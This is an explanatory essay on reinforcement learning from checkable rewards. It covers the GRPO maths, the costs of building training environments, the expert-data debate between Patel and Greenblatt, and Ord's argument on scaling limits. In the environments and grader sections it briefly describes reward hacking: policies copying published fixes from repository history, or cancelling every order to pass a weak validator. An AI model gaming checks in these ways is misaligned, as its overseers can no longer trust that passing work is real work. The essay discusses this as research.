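A program can check the answers to many problems in mathematics and programming, so neither a person nor an AI judge has to score them. Reinforcement learning made its first large gains on these problems. They provide a test of the fourth premise, that developers lacked labels more than they lacked tasks, working algorithms or compute.

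### Rewards from a program

A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer directly, so it needs no trained reward model, as *Visual-RFT* (2025) explains. A program may compare a number with an answer key or run unit tests on code. DeepSeek used two rule-based rewards for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained directly from a base model. According to *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025), one rewarded accuracy and the other rewarded following the required format.

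The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced for an earlier mathematics model. Older algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and the critic is usually as large as the policy. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

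$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the policy is asked eight times how many positive divisors 360 has. Two answers are correct (24) and earn a reward of 1, while the other six are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The table shows how the advantages depend on the number of correct answers.

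| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. (In practice the formula adds a tiny number to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero.)

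GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, as *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. It therefore penalises the earlier lines of a solution that goes wrong only in its last line. Over many groups this partly evens out, because sound steps appear more often in successful answers than in failed ones.

The algorithm also limits how far one group can move the policy. Leaving out the KL penalty, it maximises

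$$\min\big(wA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $w$ is the policy's current probability for the sampled text divided by its probability when it produced the text, and clip keeps $w$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a correct answer in the example contributes 1.73 at first and 2.08 once $w$ reaches 1.2. Raising $w$ any further adds nothing.

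### Whether labels held mathematics back

Collections of mathematics problems with known answers had existed for years before o1, so a shortage of labels does not explain why training scored by programs took until 2024 to work well. R1 therefore does not prove the fourth premise, even though programs replaced human scores and rapid progress followed.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed the delay with Patel in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. He suggested that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning could probably have produced interesting mathematics results even with GPT-3. Patel asked what had stopped the many researchers who were trying to teach models to reason in 2022. Greenblatt blamed a mixture of bugs, badly chosen settings and too little compute, since more compute can make up for settings that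 are not quite right. He was judging with hindsight, but his explanation is consistent with the fact that the answer keys already existed.

The premise is stronger for open-ended work, where there is no answer key and developers had to keep buying preference labels. Even in mathematics and programming, useful tasks ran short once the method worked, because a policy learns only from tasks it solves some of the time and so needs harder ones as it improves. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that the "gym", the set of environments in which a model practises, now limits progress more than the learning algorithm does.

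### Training environments

In January 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter published a survey of this industry by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI companies and newer labs. They describe a training environment as the actions a model can take and everything that determines their effects, such as files, programs or a simulated website. Each task adds a prompt and a grader.

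One of their examples is a copy of the Airbnb website. The task in the prompt is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates. The model clicks and types to use the site, and the grader checks its final answer. A copy of a spreadsheet program could support hundreds of tasks. In programming, an environment more often has a single task, such as fixing a bug in a repository so that a set of failing tests passes.

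| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation for training on one task | About $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 300 tasks that cost $1,000 each, the total for the environment and tasks is $2,000 per task, almost as much as the computation. But a developer can reuse the environment and tasks for its next model, while it has to pay for the computation every time. The grader can also score any number of answers, whereas a human preference covers only one pair of answers.

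Interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With $p$ at 2.5%, a group of 8 gives a usable signal 18% of the time and a group of 64 gives one 80% of the time. One interviewee suggested dropping a task at a pass rate of around 70%. A group of 8 is still usable 94% of the time at that rate, so the reason to drop the task is that compute is better used on harder ones. A task with a pass rate of zero may be either hard or impossible. One founder would keep such a task only if a second annotator had solved it without seeing the solution.

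Reward hacking was the interviewees' main worry. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or copy the fix from the repository's later history. Each loophole takes another round of work to close. Tests also miss much of what programmers value, since many solutions can pass the same tests and some are much better engineered than others.

One founder interviewed said experts were fairly easy to find, and the main bottleneck was managing them and controlling the quality of their work. A researcher at a newer lab worried about how to tell whether contractors were simply using language models. The interviewees did not describe a shortage of experts. They know the prices and the daily problems well, but several sell environments and benefit if buyers believe that good ones are scarce. Their accounts also can't show how much slower AI progress would be with fewer environments.

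### Environments that models write

A developer can ask a language model to write tasks, but asking once gives poor results. *AutoGym* reports that models of similar ability can often solve such tasks, because only the wording is difficult. If nobody specified the solution first, a person or an AI judge also has to work out afterwards what counts as success. *AutoGym* therefore starts from a blueprint and adjusts the tasks as the trained model improves.

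Other pipelines divide the work into steps. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a language model writes ten tasks for each scenario, such as an online shop, and then designs the database those tasks require. For example, a task about cancelling an order needs a table of orders with a status for each one. If the generated code fails to run, the pipeline calls a model again to summarise the error and suggest a fix, then retries.

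In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes a validation program along with each task. The program first confirms that the task works in the copied website. During training, it inspects the final state of the site and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the task is to cancel an order, the program could look up that order's status. But if it checked only that, a policy could get a reward of 1 by cancelling every order in the shop, so the program also has to check what should have stayed the same.

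The order of the steps also affects which solutions the tests accept. The pipeline in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) writes the instructions, has an agent produce a working solution, and only then writes the tests. This prevents tests that look for files no solution would create. But the tests can fit that one solution too closely and reject equally valid ones. Under GRPO, a correct answer that fails such a test gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one, so training makes the policy less likely to produce that answer.

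The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system for creating programming tasks in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the unit tests and a third writes the problem statement. In another system, agents deliberately break working software to create repair tasks, so the developer knows that a working version exists.

A model can write tasks that it cannot solve. In *ReSyn* (2026), models write reasoning problems together with programs that check the answers. For example, a program can check a completed sudoku grid even if the model that wrote the program cannot fill one in. Training with these programs gave a relative improvement of 14% over training on model-written solutions. This gives some support to the second premise, that models can judge work they cannot produce, though here a program does the judging and the model only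 has to describe what a correct answer looks like.

Model-written environments need a lot of checking. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in raw model-written web environments within a limited number of steps. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task halfway through, and a single check by a language model left many of those faults in place. A policy that solves 30% of the valid tasks would appear to solve only about 15% of all the tasks in these raw environments. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, training on 1,000 of them would waste about $1.2 million on tasks that no policy could finish.

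Policies trained on the raw environments learned little, partly because faults in the environments made them fail tasks. More thorough verification improved training, and combining it with rewards for partial progress worked best. AI can evidently do most of the work of building environments, provided that someone has designed a reliable way to check that work. These studies mostly trained small models, and leading companies do not publish how they build their environments.

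### The dispute over human experts

Patel and Greenblatt disagreed in their August debate about how much all this depends on human experts. In June, Patel had argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers need examples from human experts in every field to get the early successes that reinforcement learning depends on. Labelling companies were advertising for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel estimated that each skill took at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

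Patel also cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can distil data from a public model but cannot copy its training tricks that way, so Patel took the short gap as a sign that data drives most progress. But a model's outputs reflect everything that went into it, including data that other models generated, so the short gap is weak evidence that the important data came from people.

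In the debate, Patel described a labelling industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgement into demonstrations and training environments. Greenblatt replied that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI systems now did much of the building. Greenblatt thought that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference.

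Greenblatt has since estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on experts who label or write individual pieces of data were fixed at about $100 million a year. The estimate excludes research on how to produce better data. Greenblatt thinks most labelling depends more on generally good judgement than on expertise the model in training lacks. A further sign of this is that Anthropic's models keep improving in mathematics and security, though the company does not seem to have hired large numbers of experts in either field as labellers.

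As market evidence that data is important, Patel cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that leading companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which makes up about 1.5% of GDP even though the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt thought this comparison undercut Patel's own use of a high price as a sign of importance. The price of Mechanize is also ambiguous, because it may reflect the engineers' knowledge of how to build environments, which Greenblatt counts as research.

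The oil example shows that an input's share of the budget cannot settle what would happen without it. That depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. A standard formula from economics makes this precise:

$$Y=\big[(1-s)\,C^k+s\,H^k\big]^{1/k}$$

Here $Y$ is the rate of progress, $H$ is spending on human experts, $C$ is spending on compute, and all three equal 1 today. The experts' share of the total is $s$. $k$ measures how easily compute, including the AI labour that runs on it, can replace experts. It is positive when replacement is easy and negative when it is hard.

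Suppose a company cuts its spending on experts from $1 billion a year to $100 million and leaves the rest unchanged, so that $H$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 1.

| How easily compute replaces experts | Slowdown if compute costs 20 times as much as data | Slowdown if it costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Easily ($k=0.5$) | 6% | 12% |
| Moderately ($k$ close to 0) | 10% | 19% |
| With difficulty ($k=-1$) | 30% | 45% |

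Greenblatt's estimate fits the first two rows. Removing all experts would slow progress by only 9% or 17% in the first row, but would stop it in the last row, as Patel's oil example implies. Patel and Greenblatt were partly answering different questions, since Patel asked what would happen with no experts and Greenblatt with fewer.

The calculation also assumes that an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress whether spent on experts or on compute. Patel disputed this when he said that compute is easier to scale up than data. If a company wants to buy more good expert data but cannot find it, data's share of the budget understates its value.

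Greenblatt proposed a more direct test, which would compare two post-training pipelines. One would use today's methods and AI models but very few experts, and the other would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. Greenblatt expected the first to do quite well. The test would be awkward to run, because a model that helps build the pipeline may be better than the model it produces.

### Evidence from spending and hiring

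Zhu and Kang reached nearly the opposite conclusion about costs. Besides MiniMax-M1, they studied SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. The computation to train it cost $360. Again assuming $100 per annotation, they estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. Even at $10 each, the annotations would have cost 17 times as much as the computation.

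These ratios are compatible with Greenblatt's, because Zhu and Kang count only final training runs and Greenblatt counts all of a company's compute. Barber and Denain's figures are closer to Greenblatt's. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, while projections put OpenAI's spending on research compute at around $19 billion for 2026. The figures come from different companies, and Anthropic is the smaller.

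Zhu and Kang also found that spending on labelling grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while the cost of training computation grew 1.3-fold. Much of the labelling growth came from one company, Mercor, and they do not expect it to continue. They infer that human data will become the bottleneck if such trends persist. High spending doesn't show how much slower progress would have been without the labels, or whether AI labels would have done nearly as well.

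The kind of human work that developers buy has also changed. In February 2026 Chetan Rane, a head of product at the labelling company Scale AI, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is one manager's rough estimate for one supplier, and a rising share for reinforcement learning need not mean that older kinds of labelling declined. If reinforcement-learning work tripled from 25 units to 75 while other work stayed at 75, its share would rise from a quarter to a half.

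Large numbers of people still label ordinary chatbot answers. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors and obtained internal documents about their work for OpenAI. According to one document, a project can include more than ten thousand contractors. On one project, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, partly to make sure that the chatbot doesn't flatter users or present itself as too human, which unit tests can't check.

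The contractors are not allowed to use AI for this work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, suspicious punctuation and unusually fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

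This shows that OpenAI still wanted human judgement in September 2026, but it does not show that AI labels are worse. OpenAI could produce AI labels itself for a tiny fraction of a contractor's pay, so it gains nothing by paying a person to copy them from a chatbot. It also needs some labels that do not share its models' mistakes, if only to measure those mistakes. Human labellers are not always careful, either. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. If enough contractors secretly use AI, some of the spending that Patel regards as evidence for human expertise is paying for AI labels.

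### Transfer to work that programs cannot check

If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, developers can do much of it without labels; otherwise, they need an environment or a set of labels for each new skill. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and coverage. Models that write more programming tasks add to the quantity but do not cover skills missing from the data. Forethought warns that if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research.

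Some tasks are easy to check but hard to practise. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asked why models had improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at programming. A program can confirm that a model has bought the right item, but Amazon would block a developer who sent a thousand copies of a model through its checkout, so the developer has to build a copy of the site first. Patel calls the ability to practise a task over and over "grindability". A court case or a new business lacks it almost completely, since nobody can replay one a thousand times to see which decision made the difference.

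In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that better simulations would solve this. For most jobs, there is plenty of writing about the work but little record of people doing it, and customers may not form preferences until someone offers them a product. Even in programming, work can pass an automatic check without being acceptable. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks.

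Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. According to thezvi's summary of the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei sees plenty of generalisation beyond checkable tasks, and expects models to master the checkable ones even if that generalisation turns out to be limited. Greenblatt believes that training tasks already differ greatly from real use, and that transfer and a small amount of realistic data make up the difference. Greenblatt also struggles to name a kind of work, however hard to check, on which models have not improved a lot since GPT-4.

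That improvement is real, but it is unclear how much of it came from transfer. Developers also trained these models on human preferences, AI judges' scores and expert demonstrations for the same kinds of work, such as essay writing, and they changed the base model.

People who train models disagree about how well reinforcement learning generalises, or hedge their answers. Rane told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but that it had "fundamental limitations". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had found that mathematics tasks transferred less well than others. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, published in September, Patel (2026) asked Beren Millidge, the Beren who wrote about distillation, what might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Millidge named a lasting gap between training environments and reality, but thought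 it unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. John Schulman, who led the human-feedback work behind ChatGPT, added that poor judgement and an inability to check their own work well enough may continue to hold models back.

A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one base model, one only on checkable tasks and the other on the same tasks plus human or AI labels for, say, legal advice. Lawyers would then compare the copies' legal advice without knowing which copy wrote it. If the two did equally well, the extra labels would have been unnecessary for that kind of work.

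### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel had moved much closer to Greenblatt's position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

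Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in the subject, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that models progressed more on problems with checkable solutions than on new theories. But in this view AI research depends less on new theory than mathematics does, and it produces many results that a program can measure, such as whether a change makes training more efficient.

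Patel also revised the June argument about data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Princeton student Jerry Han describe training small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The datasets had improved mainly through better ways of collecting and filtering web pages. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concludes that machine-learning researchers can make most data improvements without expertise in any other field.

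The experiment supports Greenblatt's distinction between research on data and payments to experts, but only for pre-training. Its largest runs used $10^{19}$ FLOP, about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute, and it did not test data written by experts. It provides little evidence about post-training, which was the main subject of the August dispute and is where developers buy most of their expert data.

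Cindy Wu, a critic on social media, objected that someone has to define a metric before it can be improved, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model cannot game. Patel replied that good general measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Improvements on these measures tend to help with many kinds of task because learning methods are general. The transformer, for example, the network design behind current language models, was invented for translation. Patel's reply is a good one for research on how models learn, but it gives a developer no way to grade legal advice or a business plan. If future models cannot learn such work from a few examples, people will still have to decide what a good answer looks like.

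## How much capability more reinforcement learning buys

Even with unlimited free labels, developers would have to pay for the compute that a policy uses to practise. The argument's fifth premise is that spending more on this compute keeps adding useful skill. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, questioned this in three essays published in October 2025. He estimated that each further improvement needs so much more reinforcement learning that developers would soon be unable to afford it.

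### What OpenAI's graphs imply

Ord's main evidence is two graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both are logarithmic and that each covers a factor of about 100.

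Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. If the points keep to a straight line, the increase in compute needed for a given improvement is

$$k=10^{\Delta/s}$$

where $\Delta$ is the improvement in percentage points and $s$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for inference, which makes $s$ equal to 15. Going from 20% to 80% then takes $10^4$, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. With 16.5 points the answer would be about 4,300, so the figure is only a rough one. A later OpenAI graph, which extends to o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. That is 15.5 points per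 tenfold increase, close to Ord's figure.

Ord then converts this into steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates equated such a step with 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning compute must grow by the square of that factor, so Ord estimates that a step would take $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times more of it. Small errors in the slopes would greatly change this number. If the exponent were 1.5 instead of 2, it would be about 32,000. One reply to the essay guessed that the true figure was between 1,000 and 10,000, partly because developers would improve their training data as compute became more expensive.

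The graphs come from one company and one mathematics test. The o3 results may also reflect better methods, which would make the compute look more effective than it was. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. If it has, the old graphs overstate the compute now needed for a given improvement.

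### Longer thinking

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers better at the same length, and it can teach the model to make good use of much longer answers. Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed was its starting point. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

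| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers to the MATH problems used about 30 times as many tokens. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier attributed only about half of the gain to longer answers. They had attributed all of Sonnet 3.7's improvement with thinking turned off to training, although its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the older model's.

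The distinction matters because a developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. A thirtyfold increase in tokens is a large expense for a company that spends more on serving its models than on training them. But Epoch AI notes that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. If it fell tenfold a year, for example, the decline would offset a thirtyfold increase in about 18 months.

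Ord's split also understates what training contributes, since the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. The newer model can do so only because reinforcement learning taught it how. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. However, more reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not have done with any amount of inference.

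Some evidence suggests that the gains do not depend on ever longer answers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty on thinking time. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Its answers later grew longer again, and its accuracy rose further. Meta does not give the size of these changes.

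### One bit per attempt

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord offers a reason why reinforcement learning might be inefficient. He compares how much information, measured in bits, a model receives for each token it processes. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, each token is one of up to about 100,000 possibilities, so it can carry at most around 16 bits of information. A model that has already learned a lot can partly predict the next token, so it gains less from each one, about 3 bits for most of training by Ord's estimate. A rough check on GPT-4 gives a similar number. It had an estimated $10^{12}$ parameters, which could store about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, or about 3 bits of storage per token.

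In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If its chance of success is $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 when it is 90% and 0.08 when it is 1%. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem might take 10,000 tokens, which makes at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. An agent working on a long software task might produce a million tokens before it gets a result, and the ratio then rises to about three million.

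These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord accepts that they may matter less than they seem to, because some bits are worth much more than others. Whether a solution works is always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value.

The argument also doesn't explain the shallow slope in OpenAI's graph. If a token of reinforcement learning were always worth 1/30,000 as much as a token of pre-training, the curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but rise just as steeply. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse as training goes on. A reply to Ord suggested that longer answers could cause this. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times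 more compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope. Ord thought this could be a larger part of the explanation.

Ord's best guess is that the lack of information does more to limit how widely the new skills apply than how good they become. DeepMind's game-playing systems were far better than people at the games they had practised, but practising one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If language models follow this pattern, each additional run will produce high scores on the chosen tasks but fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. People who train models disagree about how far these skills transfer, and calculating the number of bits cannot resolve that disagreement.

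### Whether denser labels help

An AI judge can give more than one bit per attempt by marking each step. If a 10,000-token solution has 50 steps and the judge marks each one right or wrong, the marks can carry up to 50 bits. If the judge makes random mistakes on 20% of steps, each mark carries at most $1-H(0.2)\approx0.28$ bits about whether the step is right, or about 14 bits in total. That is still much more than one bit, but pre-training on the same number of tokens would provide about 30,000. If the judge is also biased against a certain style, some of what the policy learns will reflect that bias.

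The judge also uses compute to read the solution and perhaps reason about it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore counts this compute as part of the training budget when comparing ways to divide that budget.

Estimating the value of steps from repeated continuations does not raise the limit on information per token. In the earlier example with ten steps and 16 continuations from each, every estimate takes one of 17 values, so it carries at most 4.1 bits. The ten estimates together carry at most 41 bits. The solution and its continuations use about 73,000 tokens, so this is at most about 0.0006 bits per token, while a pass-or-fail mark on the 1,000-token solution alone can carry 0.001 bits per token. The method helps by showing where a solution went wrong.

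On-policy distillation, which scores every token, comes closest to giving feedback as dense as in pre-training, but it usually needs a better teacher, or hints that let a copy of the policy act as one. Denser AI labels therefore weaken Ord's argument but don't refute it. They help most on long tasks, where a single score at the end provides the least information.

### Curves that level off

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how a single training run develops. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems that a program could check, and every 100 steps they tested the policy on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped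 curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R(C)$ is the accuracy after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose that $R_0$ is 20%, $A$ is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1.

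| GPU-hours | Accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23.6% | – |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 20,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 200,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute looks like a straight line in the middle of the curve, and a developer can't tell from that section how soon it will bend.

Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours accurately predicted the rest. The fitted ceiling for ScaleRL was 61%. Some changes to a recipe raise or lower the ceiling, while others mainly change how fast the model approaches it.

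| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More exact arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| A different loss function from the common baseline | Higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Writing new answers without pausing for each update | Faster progress, similar ceiling |
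| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | Little effect on either |

The techniques' effects can overlap. When the researchers removed one technique at a time from the finished recipe, most ceilings hardly changed, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 2 points. They also found that a method can look better in a short run but fall behind in a long one, so small experiments can mislead a developer who does not fit a curve to the results.

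A program checked every answer, so inaccurate AI labels cannot explain why these policies levelled off. But each run went over the same 53,000 or so problems several times. The experiments measured the ceiling for one model, one training recipe and one set of problems, and they do not show where it would be if the developer kept adding harder problems.

The curves also rise much faster than OpenAI's. Under the formula, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times more compute. In one comparison, $B$ was about 2 for ScaleRL, which means nine times more compute. In Ord's estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more compute. A single curve from 0% to 100% would need a $B$ of about 0.3 to rise that slowly. The tests and models differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. One possible explanation for the gap is that OpenAI's long line joins several curves,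 as the company moved to harder problems and better training recipes.

### Experiments in 2026

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a run's compute among problems per batch, answers per problem and training steps. With more compute, it was better to sample more answers to each problem, up to a point. On one set of problems, going from 512 answers to 2,048 brought no further improvement. The researchers expect such a limit whenever the base model and the problems stay fixed. The extra answers made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones.

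The shape of the curve also remains uncertain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. An S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, but the other model levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics and much less reliable for programming and planning.

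The same study tested whether training let a model solve more problems or only made it more reliable on those it could already solve. On BoxNet, a planning task, training on mathematics raised the success rate of a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On several mathematics tests, however, the single-attempt success rate rose while the share solved in 1,024 attempts fell. The trained model used fewer approaches to each problem, although 12.7% of its answers took an approach that did not appear in 16 samples from the original model. A developer who measures only single attempts can miss this loss of variety, which may limit later training.

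Meta reports a better result for Muse Spark. Its success rates on a single attempt and within 16 attempts both rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose steadily on tasks that were not in the training data. This is useful evidence from a large commercial model, but the graphs show training steps instead of compute, and later steps use more compute because the answers are longer.

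Accuracy has to level off as it nears 100%, so Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used a measure without a ceiling in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents on two video games and gave each agent an Elo rating, as in chess, by comparing its scores with those of other agents. Every tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a 224-point lead means winning about 78% of the time. The ratings were much easier to predict than average game scores. In one game, though, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers argue that no scaling law will hold for every environment. The agents were small networks, not language models, but the study shows that how fast capability seems to grow depends partly on the measure.

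### Why early growth was cheap

Reinforcement learning began as such a small part of training that developers could increase it enormously without noticing the cost. Suppose it uses $r$ times as much compute as pre-training and a developer increases it by a factor of $k$. The total training compute then grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1+kr}{1+r}$$

The table shows what four successive tenfold increases would cost.

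| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times |

If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 15 points on some test, the first 15 points require 9% more total training compute and the third 15 require 450% more. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning roughly a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly a million. Ord calculated that xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, would have to replace every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each.

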